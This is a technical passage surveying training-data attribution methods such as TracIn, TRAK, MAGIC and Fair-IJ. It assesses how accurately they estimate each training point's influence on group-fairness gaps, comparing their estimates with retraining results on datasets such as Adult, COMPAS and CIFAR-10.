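TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, gives each training point credit for the changes that occur when training uses it. Pruthi and colleagues applied it to the loss on a test example, but any smooth measurement will do. For a smooth surrogate $\tilde F$ of a fairness gap, with the signs of $D_i$, the score is

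$$T_i = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \eta_k \, \nabla \tilde F(\theta_k)^\top \nabla \ell(z_i, \theta_k)$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the vector of parameters at the $k$th saved checkpoint, $\eta_k$ is the step size and $b$ is the number of points in a batch. The formula assumes that training uses each point once between checkpoints. A step on point $i$ moves the parameters against the gradient of that point's loss. If the gradient of the gap points in the opposite direction to this gradient, the step widens the gap and the score is negative.

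With ten checkpoints, the analyst needs ten gradients of the gap and ten gradients for each training point, which takes about as much computation as ten epochs of training.

If the steps are small and the checkpoints are frequent, all the points' scores add up to roughly the gap before training minus the gap after. An untrained network often gives everyone a similar probability, so its gap is near zero. Each score is then a share of the final gap, somewhat like a Shapley value.

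Pruthi and colleagues tested TracIn mainly on mislabelled data. They changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and ranked the training pictures by each one's influence on its own loss. The top 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled pictures, compared with less than 50% for influence functions. The mislabelled pictures near the top included more deer and frogs at the 30th checkpoint and more trucks at the 150th. The ranking is useful for finding bad labels, but the experiment doesn't test what happens when someone deletes a point and retrains the model.

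### Why a TracIn score isn't a leave-one-out influence

Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that earlier methods define influence by changing the training set. TracIn keeps the training set fixed and follows changes over time.

The difference can be very large. Suppose a model has one parameter, $\theta$, which starts at 0. Ten people all have label 1, and training takes one step for each person. Each step moves $\theta$ half of the remaining distance to 1, so after ten steps $\theta$ is 0.999. If we measure $\theta$ itself, TracIn attributes 0.5 of the rise to the first person, 0.25 to the second and only 0.001 to the tenth.

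Deleting any one of the ten people leaves nine steps, which take $\theta$ to 0.998, so each person's true effect is about 0.001. TracIn's score for the first person is about 500 times too large because it leaves out the later steps, which would have covered nearly all of the same distance.

Pruthi and colleagues consider the leave-one-out question inferior when the data contain copies, since deleting one copy may change nothing. That is a reasonable argument for using TracIn to share out credit. But a lender can't use the score to find out what deleting a record would do.

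### TRAK

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) adapts the leave-one-out formula for logistic regression to neural networks. It treats the network as approximately linear in its parameters near the end of training, so each training point acts like a row in a logistic regression whose features are the gradients of the network's output.

Each row has one entry per network parameter, so for Jordan's fastest CIFAR-10 network the rows would take up as much space as 50,000 retrained models, about 394 gigabytes. TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix $P$, which compresses it while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients. With 2,000 numbers per point, the rows take up 0.4 gigabytes.

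Let $p_i$ be the probability that the network gives to the correct label of point $i$, and let $\phi_i$ be the compressed gradient of $\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$. If $\Phi$ is the table of all these rows, the single-model estimate for a smooth gap is

$$D_i \approx -\left(P^\top \nabla \tilde F\right)^\top (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \phi_i \,(1-p_i)$$

This is close to an influence function with an approximate Hessian. It omits the leverage correction, which Park and colleagues found made little difference.

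TRAK averages the components of its formula over several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, to reduce the effect of chance in training. Checkpoints from one run can replace some of the separate models. Because of this averaging, TRAK estimates a point's average influence.

TRAK's last step sets small scores to zero, because a single prediction often depends on only a few training points. A fairness gap combines predictions for the whole evaluation set, so many small influences may matter. An analyst should probably check the scores before and after this step.

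### Differentiating the whole run

Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC accounts for the later steps that TracIn ignores. It gives each training point a weight $w_i$, as influence functions do. For plain gradient descent, one training step on the batch $B_t$ is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta_t}{b}\sum_{i \in B_t} w_i \nabla \ell(z_i, \theta_t)$$

The whole run is a long chain of these formulas. The chain rule therefore gives the derivative of the final gap with respect to every weight, which is a metagradient. Write $a_t$ for the derivative of the final gap with respect to the parameters at step $t$. The calculation works backwards:

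1. Start with $a_T = \nabla \tilde F(\theta_T)$, the gradient of the gap at the end of training.
2. Load the parameters and the batch from the preceding step, $t$.
3. For each point in the batch, add $\frac{\eta_t}{b}\, a_{t+1}^\top \nabla \ell(z_i, \theta_t)$ to that point's score.
4. Compute $a_t = (I - \eta_t H_t)\, a_{t+1}$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch's average loss, and return to item 2 until reaching the start of training.

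Each point's final score estimates its $D_i$. The formula in item 3 is TracIn's with $a_{t+1}$ in place of the gradient of the gap at the current parameters. The factor $I - \eta_t H_t$ describes how a training step shrinks or enlarges an earlier change. In the ten-person example, every later step halves the change, and MAGIC computes the correct effect of 0.001 for each person.

For optimisers such as Adam, which keep running averages of past gradients, the calculation also differentiates through those averages. MAGIC keeps the starting parameters and data order fixed, so it estimates fixed-run influence.

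The derivative is exact apart from rounding, but MAGIC still predicts the effect of a deletion by extrapolating along a straight line from $w_i = 1$ to $w_i = 0$. If the example had two people who took five steps each, removing one would lower $\theta$ by 0.030, but MAGIC would predict a drop of 0.005, because deleting half the training data is too large a change for a straight line to approximate well.

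### What REPLAY stores and recomputes

The backward calculation needs the parameters from every step in reverse order. Software for automatic differentiation normally stores every intermediate number, which takes terabytes even for a model of handwritten digits. Storing only the state after each step takes less space, but still too much for large models.

In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) solve this with an algorithm called REPLAY. It divides the run into $k$ segments and saves the state at the start of each. To work back through the last segment, it retrains from that segment's saved state and divides the segment into $k$ smaller ones. It repeats this division until it has $k$ consecutive states in memory, then differentiates through them, deletes them and moves to the preceding ones. Training must be deterministic, or the recomputed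 states won't match the original run.

For a run of $T$ steps, the algorithm keeps on the order of $k\log_k T$ states and performs about $T(1+\log_k T)$ training steps, not counting the differentiation. For Ilyas and Engstrom's 600-step CIFAR-10 run, with $k = 25$, it saves about 50 states and performs about three times the original number of steps. A network with 10 million parameters, trained with one running average, has a state of about 80 megabytes. Saving 50 states takes about 4 gigabytes, while saving all 600 would take 48 gigabytes.

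In practice, one backward calculation takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, according to Ilyas and Engstrom. Retraining once without each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 points would take at least 10,000 times as much compute as the backward calculation.

### Why training must be smooth

Even an exact metagradient can be useless for predicting the effect of deleting a point. If a small change in the point's weight alters the course of training, the final gap may jump up and down as the weight falls from 1 to 0. The slope at 1 then doesn't predict the gap at 0. Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training programs often produced infinite metagradients, which were generally unhelpful for improving the training set-up.

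One way to check for this problem is to train three times: on the original data, after a small change to the data, and after twice that change. Training is smooth if the parameters keep moving in the same direction from one run to the next. On CIFAR-10, training became smoother with wider networks, smaller final outputs, and a different placement of the layers that normalise the network's internal values. These changes usually reduce accuracy only slightly.

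Ilyas and Engstrom also describe a simpler remedy, which is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point. The scores then omit anything the model learned in those first steps.

Both remedies are awkward for a bank that already has a model in use. If the original training wasn't smooth, changing the program produces a different model, in which the training points may have different influences. If the bank didn't record the data order and random choices, it can't replay the run. MAGIC is much easier to use when the developer plans for it before training.

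### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers usually test these methods with the linear datamodeling score, or LDS, which Park and colleagues proposed. The analyst removes random sets $R_1, \dots, R_m$ of equal size and retrains without each one. Adding up the single-point estimates gives a prediction for each set. The score is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual changes:

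$$\text{LDS} = \rho\left(\Big\{\sum_{i \in R_j} \hat D_i\Big\}_{j=1}^{m},\; \Big\{F(\hat\theta_{-R_j}) - F(\hat\theta)\Big\}_{j=1}^{m}\right)$$

Park and colleagues write that 100 to 500 retrained models are enough for a good estimate when averaging over many test examples.

Ilyas and Engstrom report that, with 1% of the data removed, MAGIC has an LDS of 0.96 for ResNet-9, an image network, on CIFAR-10. Its LDS is 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on instructions. The earlier methods TRAK and EK-FAC, the layer-by-layer version of influence functions, scored about 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes well, whereas the earlier methods' predictions were on the wrong scale.

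Part of this advantage comes from the test itself. The retrained models all used the same random choices, which favors MAGIC because TRAK estimates an average over training runs. Even a perfect estimate of average influence could score poorly on this test if most of a point's effect depended on the particular run. Park and colleagues' own tests of TRAK average five retrained models for each subset.

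Other researchers have since repeated the measurements. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, retrained 300 models for each share of data removed. *Bergson* (2026), which describes an open-source data attribution library, reports scores comparable to the original ones for the language model GPT-2, based on 400 retrained models.

| Source | Model and data | 1% removed | 5% removed |
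|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 0.96 | – |
| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma-2B, instructions | 0.97 | – |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-2-style model, short stories | 0.995 | 0.996 |

### From random subsets to single points

Each of these tests removed a group of points, such as 500 images (1%) on CIFAR-10. The results are still informative about single points. Chen and colleagues prove that if the effects of the removed points add up, the correlation between estimated and true effects is the same across many random sets as it is across single points. An LDS of 0.96 would then mean that the single-point estimates are very good overall, though any one of them could be wrong.

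The strength of this argument depends on why the score is below 1. If the cause is curvature, removing fewer points makes the linear approximation more accurate, so single-point estimates should score higher than 0.96.

But if the cause is erratic jumps in training that are as large after one deletion as after 500, a correlation of 0.96 for sets of 500 corresponds to only about 0.15 for single points. The combined effect of 500 random points is typically about 22 times as large as the effect of one, so it stands out much more clearly from the jumps.

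The results on CIFAR-10 favour curvature over jumps of constant size as the explanation. Constant jumps would matter less as more points were removed, so the score would rise, but Chen and colleagues found that it fell from 0.91 to 0.78. MAGIC's estimates for single points are therefore probably good when training is smooth. Checking them directly would give much better evidence and take only a few hundred retraining runs.

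Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested single points in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, but they used methods related to MAGIC rather than MAGIC itself. They left a point out of one training step, kept it in all the others, and finished the run. This matches fixed-run influence only if training uses each point once.

Their best method accounts for the optimiser, AdamW, whereas an earlier method assumed plain gradient descent. On a small image network at a moderate learning rate, this raised the rank correlation with retraining from 0.12 to 0.51. Across all settings, the best method's correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.84. They were lowest at high learning rates and when many steps remained after the deletion, and nearly perfect close to the end of training. Deng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to the linear approximation, which MAGIC also uses. So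 the high scores for random subsets don't justify trusting single-point estimates in an ordinary, unsmoothed training run.

### One backward pass for a fairness gap

MAGIC needs a separate backward calculation for each measurement. Estimating the influence on each of 10,000 people's losses would take as much computation as 30,000 to 50,000 training runs, so there would be little reason to use MAGIC instead of retraining. A fairness gap is a single measurement, so one backward calculation estimates every training point's influence on it, as one linear solve does for influence functions.

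*GUILD* (2026) uses MAGIC in a similar way for models that learn by imitating demonstrations. It takes one overall measure of performance and computes a score for every demonstration in the training data.

An analyst can estimate each training point's effect on all four fairness gaps with only four backward calculations. The analyst divides the evaluation set by group and true label into four cells, then runs one calculation for the average predicted probability in each. The smooth versions of demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity are all functions of these four averages and the known cell sizes, so the chain rule turns the four sets of scores into estimates for any of the gaps. Together, the four calculations would take about as much computation as 12 to 20 training runs. They also give the change in each signed difference, so the analyst can take absolute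 values afterwards and avoid differentiating the absolute value at zero.

MAGIC still needs a smooth surrogate, so even a perfect estimate may be wrong about real decisions.

No published test appears to compare TracIn, TRAK or MAGIC scores for a group-fairness gap with the results of retraining. Yao and Liu use a differentiable version of the demographic parity gap, but they combine it with influence functions at the final parameters. The nearest work is probably *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024), which uses TRAK to select training data and measures accuracy for the worst-served group. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, that accuracy rose from 58% to 87%. However, worst-group accuracy isn't a gap between groups, and a successful selection doesn't show that each point's score was right.

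The missing test would be fairly simple. Someone could train a model on an ordinary fairness dataset, run MAGIC on the smooth gap, and retrain a few hundred times, leaving out a different point each time. Measuring both the smooth gap and the real one on the retrained models could also show how much of the error comes from the surrogate.

### Many measurements from fewer backward passes

Sometimes an analyst does want a score for every pair of training point and evaluated person, for example because the groups to compare aren't settled yet. Chen and colleagues developed two methods for this, MAGE and SPELL. A single backward calculation can measure any weighted sum of people's results, and both methods use weighted sums that reveal as much as possible about the full table of influences. After each backward calculation, a forward one shows how the new measurement relates to each person's row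 of the table.

MAGE is designed to get the numbers in the whole table right, so people with large influences count most. SPELL is designed to achieve a high LDS and gives every person equal importance. For 500 test pictures from CIFAR-10 and 100 backward calculations, MAGE's error was 16% of the table's overall size, compared with 78% for SPELL, but SPELL had the higher LDS when 1% of the data was removed, 0.45 against 0.34. Running MAGIC separately for all 500 pictures gave an LDS of 0.91.

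That is a large loss of accuracy for a fivefold saving. If the analyst already knows which gap matters, running one backward calculation directly on that gap makes more sense.

### Numerical overflow in long runs

The potential savings are greatest for large language models. Retraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model without each of a million documents in turn would cost 2.75 trillion dollars. One backward calculation would cost three to five times as much as training the model once, or about 8 to 14 million dollars, and would cover every document.

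But the method may not work over such long runs. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 86 million parameters from scratch on web text and arithmetic, then applied MAGIC to all 30,518 steps. The metagradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step backwards through training. At 0.5% per step, a number grows by a factor of $10^{38}$ in about 17,500 steps, and $10^{38}$ is close to the largest number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can represent. Almost 45% of the text blocks received no finite score.

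Limiting the size of the metagradient at each step made every score finite but didn't make them accurate. In two runs the LDS was 0.17 and 0.22, which Lee and colleagues could not distinguish from chance with only 12 retrained models per run. A stronger setting of the constant that stabilises the optimiser stopped the model from learning the arithmetic.

Results were much better over short stretches of training. Starting from a saved checkpoint, Lee and colleagues got an LDS of 0.99 over 25 steps with the 86-million-parameter model, and 0.86 to 0.99 over 100 steps with a larger one. Over 400 steps the LDS fell to −0.08, although those steps also used smaller batches, so length may not be the only cause. Scores for a short stretch also omit what the model learned from the same text earlier in training, which leave-one-out influence includes.

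The rankings of single blocks did not carry over to other runs either. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, the batch size or the optimiser, the correlations between rankings ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. But the kinds of text with the most extreme scores stayed the same. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were two to three times as common among the most helpful and most harmful blocks as in the training data.

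This is a serious problem for a lender who needs the average influence. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging MAGIC's estimates over several seeds. If the scores from two runs had a correlation of 0.05, the lender would need to average about 80 runs to get a correlation of 0.9 with the scores' true average. Including the backward calculations, that would take as much computation as 240 to 400 training runs, far less than training the 190,000 models needed to compare random subsets in the earlier example. If the correlation between two runs were 0.01, the lender would need more than 400 runs.

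## Removing the points the estimates single out, and checking by retraining

An analyst with a score for every training point will usually act on many of them at once. A lender might delete the 500 records with the most harmful scores and retrain. Checking such a deletion takes far fewer runs than checking a single point. In the earlier example, a point that moves the gap by 0.0002 needed 80,000 runs on each side, while a set that moves it by 0.02 would need eight.

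Choosing the set is harder, because each score describes the deletion of one point while all the others stay.

### Why the scores need not add up

Write $U$ for the set of removed points and $k$ for their number. The simplest estimate of the set's group influence adds up the influence-function estimates for its members:

$$F(\hat\theta_{-U}) - F(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla F(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\sum_{i \in U} g_i$$

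This first-order sum can be far too small when the points resemble one another. Suppose a least-squares regression has two identical training points, each with leverage 0.4 and residual $e$. In units of $(X^\top X)^{-1}x\,e$, deleting one copy moves the coefficients by 1.67, so the exact single-point effects add up to 3.33. Ordinary influence functions, which ignore leverage, give a sum of only 2. Deleting both copies moves the coefficients by 10, because when only one is deleted, the other keeps the fit close to where it was.

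The sum also uses the slope and curvature at the original minimum, although every deletion moves the minimum. In the earlier four-point model, the parameter $t$ is the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10. The formula estimates that removing the 1 raises $t$ by 0.75 and removing the 2 raises it by 0.5, a total of 1.25. Removing both actually raises $t$ by 2.5, from 4 to 6.5. This is twice the estimate because the formula divides by four points and only two are left.

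Even with perfect estimates of the parameters, adding up the $D_i$ can give the wrong change in the gap, because the gap is an absolute value. Suppose the signed gap is 0.05 and each of three deletions lowers it by 0.03. Each $D_i$ is then −0.03, and their sum is −0.09. But removing all three points takes the signed gap to −0.04, so the absolute gap falls by only 0.01. Working with signed changes avoids this error, as it does for a single point.

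Bhatt and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of points of each size and compared the sum of the points' individual unfairness scores with the score of the whole set. On LSAT, a law-student dataset with only three features, the sums still agreed with the whole-set scores as the sets grew. On Adult, sums of leave-one-out scores also agreed as the sets grew, but sums of influence-function scores agreed only for small sets.

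Random sets are an easy test, as they were for MAGIC. The points with the most harmful scores often resemble one another, and adding up individual scores works worst for similar points. Bhatt and colleagues wrote their paper largely because of this resemblance. In the LSAT data, seven of the eight points with the most influence on unfairness represented men who had passed their first year, most of them with low test scores.

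### A second-order correction

A better estimate allows for the smaller dataset and for the curvature that the removed points take with them. Let $H_U$ be the average Hessian of the points in the set. One Newton step towards the new minimum moves the parameters by

$$\big(nH - kH_U\big)^{-1}\sum_{i\in U} g_i$$

Inverting a new matrix for every candidate set takes a lot of computation. The second-order estimate replaces that inverse with the first two terms of a series:

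$$\hat\theta_{-U} - \hat\theta \approx \frac{1}{n-k}\left[I - \frac{k}{n-k}\left(I - H^{-1}H_U\right)\right]H^{-1}\sum_{i \in U} g_i$$

The factor $1/(n-k)$ corrects for the smaller number of points, and on its own it gives the exact answer in the four-point model. The bracketed term matters when the loss on the removed points has different curvature from the loss on the rest of the data. A set of similar points contributes much of the curvature in a few directions, and the bracketed term increases the parameter change in those directions.

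For the two identical points, the second-order estimate is 3.6, which is closer than the first-order 2 but still far from the true movement of 10. If each copy had a leverage of 0.05, the first-order sum would be 2, the second-order estimate 2.2 and the true movement 2.22. The correction therefore works well when the fit depends moderately on the removed set, but is too small when the fit depends on it heavily.

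Pradhan and colleagues take this correction from earlier work by Basu, You and Feizi. The formula they print omits one of the divisions by $n-k$, which would make the second term much too large, so it is safer to implement the correction starting from the Newton step. They multiply the estimated change in the parameters by the gradient of the gap, so their estimate still treats the gap itself as linear in the parameters.

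### Gopher's search for responsible subsets

A list of 500 harmful records is hard to interpret, so the Gopher system looks for sets that a few conditions can describe, such as "women under 45". It scores each set by its causal responsibility, the share of the original gap that disappears when the model is retrained without the set. This is FairDebugger's score with the sign reversed, so a positive value means the gap narrows.

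Pradhan and colleagues call a set of training points a root cause of bias if removing the set narrows the gap without reversing it. By that definition, a model can have many root causes, and their responsibilities need not add up to 1.

Like FairDebugger, which came later, Gopher builds longer descriptions from shorter ones and keeps an added condition only if it improves the score. Gopher estimates the effect of removing each set, whereas FairDebugger deletes the sets exactly. In the main experiments, each set had to cover at least 5% of the training data. Gopher then ranks the remaining sets by responsibility divided by the share of the data they cover, and skips any that overlap too much with one already chosen.

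These rules keep the search manageable. On German Credit, allowing up to four conditions produced 13,625 candidates in 17.5 seconds, and allowing six produced 62,955 in about 25 minutes. Retraining for each of those 62,955 sets would take over 17 hours at one second per run.

To test the estimates, Pradhan and colleagues removed subsets of German Credit and retrained a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network with ten hidden units. They compared the measured changes in three fairness gaps with the first-order sum, the second-order estimate and a single step of gradient descent on the remaining data. The second-order estimates came closest to the retraining results, especially when the removal changed the parameters only slightly. Errors grew with the size of the removed subset. Retraining typically took more than 100 times as long as the slowest estimate, even though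 each run started from the trained model's parameters.

How much time the estimates save depends on how many subsets the search examines. For a network on Adult, Gopher took about 1,800 seconds to prepare gradients and the Hessian, then 56 seconds to search. Retraining without one subset took over 10 seconds, so the estimates are faster than retraining only if the search covers more than about 185 subsets.

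The highest-ranked set on German Credit, people aged 45 or over whom the dataset records as women, made up 5% of the training data. When Pradhan and colleagues retrained a logistic regression without them, the demographic parity gap between age groups fell by 55.2%. The next set, men aged 45 or over who had duly repaid all their credits, made up 6.25% of the data and accounted for 35.8% of the gap. Most of the older people in these sets had good credit labels, so removing them weakened the link between age and good credit.

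The fall of 55.2% comes from actual retraining, but Gopher, like FairDebugger, chose the set using the same test data on which it reports the result. German Credit also doesn't reliably record sex, so the description "older women" may be wrong, although deleting those rows did produce the fall.

The estimates were much worse for the network on Adult, where they greatly understated the effects of removing sets. Gopher's three highest-ranked sets each covered 6% to 8% of the data, and removing any one of them narrowed the gap by at most 12%. Removing all married people, about 47% of the data, almost eliminated the gap. Pradhan and colleagues attribute this set's low rank to its size. But its true responsibility divided by its share of the data is about 2.1, compared with 1.8 or less for the three top-ranked sets. The ranking used estimated responsibility, so an estimate that was too low for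 such a large set would explain the discrepancy. The search missed these records, which are known to be misleading because Adult lists household income for married people.

Pradhan and colleagues also tried changing records instead of deleting them. Gopher looks for one change to apply to every record in a set and predicts the result with a single gradient step. For the highest-ranked set on German Credit, changing the records to those of men under 45 narrowed the gap by 42%, less than deletion did. On Adult, changing the marital status of divorced, separated and widowed people aged 45 or over to married narrowed it by 13.8%, compared with 13.3% for deletion. These changes can show which features of a set matter, but a lender could hardly train a model on records with made-up ages.

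### Fair-IJ's edit of the trained model

Sattigeri and colleagues avoid retraining even after they have chosen the points. Their method, Fair-IJ, ranks the training points by estimated influence on a smooth gap, measured on a validation set. It then moves the parameters to where the first-order sum places them after the $k$ most harmful points are gone:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{fair}} = \hat\theta + c\sum_{i \in U} H^{-1} g_i$$

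The derivation gives $c = 1/n$, but Sattigeri and colleagues tune both $c$ and the number of points removed, $k$, on the validation set. They try 40 values of $k$ up to 2,000 and keep the settings with the smallest gap.

They prove only that dropping every point with a harmful score minimises a linear approximation of the gap. In practice, dropping a limited number worked better, as one would expect when the approximation's errors grow with the number of points dropped. They also tried dropping only points that harmed both fairness and the model's loss, and found no consistent benefit.

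On separate test data, adjusting for the 500 most harmful points reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.18 to 0.01 on Adult and from 0.17 to 0.03 on CivilComments, where one group consists of comments that mention Muslims. On a dataset about public health insurance in California, the gap between black and white people fell from 0.22 to 0.01. Sattigeri and colleagues plot accuracy on Adult and describe the loss of performance as not substantial.

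The accuracy reported for CivilComments is balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on toxic comments and its accuracy on harmless ones. Random guessing scores 50%. The models in the table add a small trainable part to BERT or T5, two existing language models.

| Model | Fairness gap | Gap before and after | Balanced accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, linear output layer | Demographic parity | 0.246 → 0.011 | 58.4% → 57.1% |
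| BERT, nonlinear output layers | Demographic parity | 0.261 → 0.008 | 59.3% → 58.6% |
| BERT, linear output layer | Equalized odds | 0.314 → 0.125 | 58.4% → 58.6% |
| T5, four trainable input tokens | Demographic parity | 0.170 → 0.008 | 59.9% → 55.2% |
| T5, four trainable input tokens | Equalized odds | 0.150 → 0.019 | 59.9% → 52.8% |

The BERT models' performance dropped only slightly, but the T5 model in the last row fell from 9.9 points above guessing to 2.8. A model that gives everyone the same decision has no demographic parity or equalized odds gap, so part of T5's improvement in fairness may come from distinguishing less between comments.

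For BERT with nonlinear output layers, adding a fairness penalty during training reduced the demographic parity gap to 0.054 with a balanced accuracy of 58.2%, while Fair-IJ reduced it to 0.008 with 58.6%. On the tabular datasets, other fairness methods often balanced fairness and accuracy better when they started from the edited model than from the original one.

### Whether the edited model matches a retrained one

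Sattigeri and colleagues don't report a comparison between the edited model and one retrained without the same points, and there are reasons to expect a difference. They tuned the length of the edit to make the fairness gap small, so the edit no longer estimates how far deleting the points would move the parameters. They also chose the points using influence functions on a neural network, where such estimates often disagree with retraining.

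The smaller gap can't fill in for the missing comparison. For a short edit, the change in the smooth gap is

$$c\sum_{i \in U} \nabla F(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} g_i$$

Fair-IJ selects the points whose terms are negative, so a short enough edit must narrow the smooth gap on the validation set, even if retraining without those points would leave the gap unchanged. The edit's success therefore shows that the selected gradients give a direction that narrows the gap, but it does not show whether the selected records produced the gap.

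This objection matters little to someone who only wants a fairer model, because they can judge the edited model by its fairness gap and accuracy on test data. But a bank that tells a regulator "these 500 records caused the disparity" needs the retrained model to support that claim. Comparing the edited model with a retrained one would have been easy on Adult, where training is quick.

### Removing points and retraining

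Bhatt and colleagues did retrain their model after removing points. They scored the training points for their influence on unfairness, removed them in batches of 5% of the data, and trained a new logistic regression after each batch until 60% was gone. On COMPAS, which has 5,278 records in their version, removing the first two batches reduced unfairness by almost 70%, as mentioned earlier. That figure comes from the training data, so it doesn't show how the model would treat new defendants.

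In a stricter version of the experiment, they scored points on validation data and measured unfairness on a separate test set. Removing the first few percent of points still reduced unfairness. The best results came from their selection method, which gives up some influence to choose points that differ from one another. On all four tabular datasets, it did better than removing points at random or by score alone.

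Choosing by score alone can distort the training data. In the LSAT experiment, women made up 45% of the training data but 80% of the first 5% of points removed this way, and the resulting model performed poorly. With the more varied selection, women made up half of the removed points.

Rescoring after each deletion can reduce the errors that come from adding up old scores. When Bhatt and colleagues rescored this way for the first ten points, unfairness fell steadily on three datasets. On COMPAS, no point had a harmful score after the second deletion. Elsewhere in the paper, scoring COMPAS once marked 598 points as harmful. The two experiments may have used different evaluation data, but the contrast suggests that a long list of harmful points can go out of date after very few deletions.

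Bhatt and colleagues also counted the harmful points found by leave-one-out retraining and by influence functions.

| Dataset | Harmful by retraining | Of these, classified correctly | Harmful by influence functions | Of these, classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 87 | 26 | 428 | 418 |
| Bank Marketing | 66 | 38 | 305 | 294 |
| COMPAS | 614 | 325 | 598 | 519 |
| LSAT | 158 | 50 | 72 | 70 |

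On Adult, at least 341 of the 428 points that influence functions marked as harmful were not harmful when checked by retraining. Part of the reason may be that small changes in predicted probabilities rarely change decisions. On LSAT, retraining found at least 86 harmful points that influence functions missed. These models are logistic regressions, for which influence functions usually work well, so the counts are a reason not to trust the sign of a small estimated score. The estimates may agree better with retraining for the points with the largest scores, but the counts don't show whether they do.

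### Changing weights instead of deleting

Bhatt and colleagues suggest that deletion may be too harsh and that future methods could reduce the weight of harmful points instead. Li and Liu proposed such a reweighting method in 2022. *IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents another and compares it with several earlier methods, apparently including Li and Liu's under the name CostFree.

IFFair estimates how removing each training point would change the total loss of each group. Points that favour one group over the other are candidates for a lower weight. The more flexible of its two versions gives point $i$ the weight $1 - a_i$, with $a_i$ between 0 and 1, and minimises the total reduction $\sum a_i$ while meeting two targets, one for the predicted difference between the groups and one for the predicted overall loss. IFFair then retrains the model with the new weights.

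Both predictions are sums of single-point estimates, so the method depends on additivity as much as deletion does. This form of reweighting is also close to deletion, because a linear problem with only two targets has an optimal solution in which at most two of the weights lie strictly between 0 and 1. All the other points keep their full weight or lose it entirely. The method therefore gains little from using partial changes in weight, which normally suit a straight-line estimate better than full deletions do.

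Yang and colleagues tested IFFair on seven datasets with four fairness measures: demographic parity, the gap in false positive rates, the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates, and the gap in error rates. With logistic regression, the flexible version more than halved the gap in 19 of the 28 combinations of dataset and measure, and they report that no gap widened.

The method was less effective for neural networks, where it more than halved the gap in 10 of the 28 combinations. This may be partly because Yang and colleagues computed the influence from the network's last layer only. On COMPAS, the demographic parity gap fell from 0.160 to 0.084, while accuracy fell from 62.0% to 61.7%. On Adult, the gap fell from 0.193 to 0.173. CostFree did better on Adult, reducing the gap to 0.168 or 0.160 depending on which gap it targeted, but worse on COMPAS, where it reduced the gap to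 0.103 or 0.111.

### Finding wrong labels

If a record has the wrong label, correcting it is better than deleting it or lowering its weight. Label errors can also be systematic and affect one group more than another, as when doctors miss a disease more often in one group of patients. To test whether influence scores can find such errors, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) deliberately introduced label errors in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*.

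They first trained a small network to tell handwritten 4s from 9s in MNIST, after relabelling 20% of the 9s in the training data as 4s. For each training image, they averaged its estimated influence on the loss over the test images that the network misclassified. To reduce computation, they used only the diagonal of the Hessian. At one threshold, the scores flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels and 0.40% of the correct ones. Given the size of the dataset, that is about 1,070 wrong labels and 42 correct ones, so about 96% of the flagged images were mislabelled.

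The results were weaker on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, where the network had to detect fluid around the lungs. Jørgensen and colleagues changed 20% of the positive labels to negative and used the Hessian of the last layer. Wrong labels still tended to score higher, but many correct ones also scored high. For one misclassified X-ray, only three of the ten most harmful training images had a changed label. They consider this more than chance would produce. If 20% of all the labels were wrong, ten images drawn at random would include three or more wrong labels about a third of the time. The true share was lower because they changed only positive labels, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but one X-ray is still weak evidence.

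These scores measure influence on loss, not on a fairness gap. The researchers also changed labels only in the training data, whereas a bank's evaluation labels may be biased too. If the same loan officers labelled both sets, a model that reproduced their bias would seem to make no mistake. Demographic parity doesn't use labels, so scores for that gap can't distinguish a wrong label from a right one that has the same effect.

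Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, use retraining to test whether a decision about one person depends on a few labels. Trying every set of ten labels out of 10,000 would take $2.74 \times 10^{33}$ training runs, so they first rank the labels. One ranking is by how much each label would affect the prediction in a linear regression, and the other is by how similarly the network's hidden units respond to the training example and to the person in question. They then flip labels one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, keeping the earlier flips and retraining after each new one, until the prediction changes or they reach a limit.

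Kim and colleagues tested this on more than 1,100 cases from seven fairness datasets and report that it was faster and more effective than several methods based on influence functions. A successful search proves that different labels could have led to a different decision, but not that the original labels were wrong.

### Whether high-scoring points are bad data

The language of this research suggests that harmful points are faulty. The title of the Fair-IJ paper, for example, refers to "biased training data points". The MNIST experiment supports that view, and so does a test in which Pradhan and colleagues planted harmful records in training data. A standard outlier detector found none of them. When the researchers clustered the data and ranked the clusters by estimated influence, the top two contained almost 70% of the planted records.

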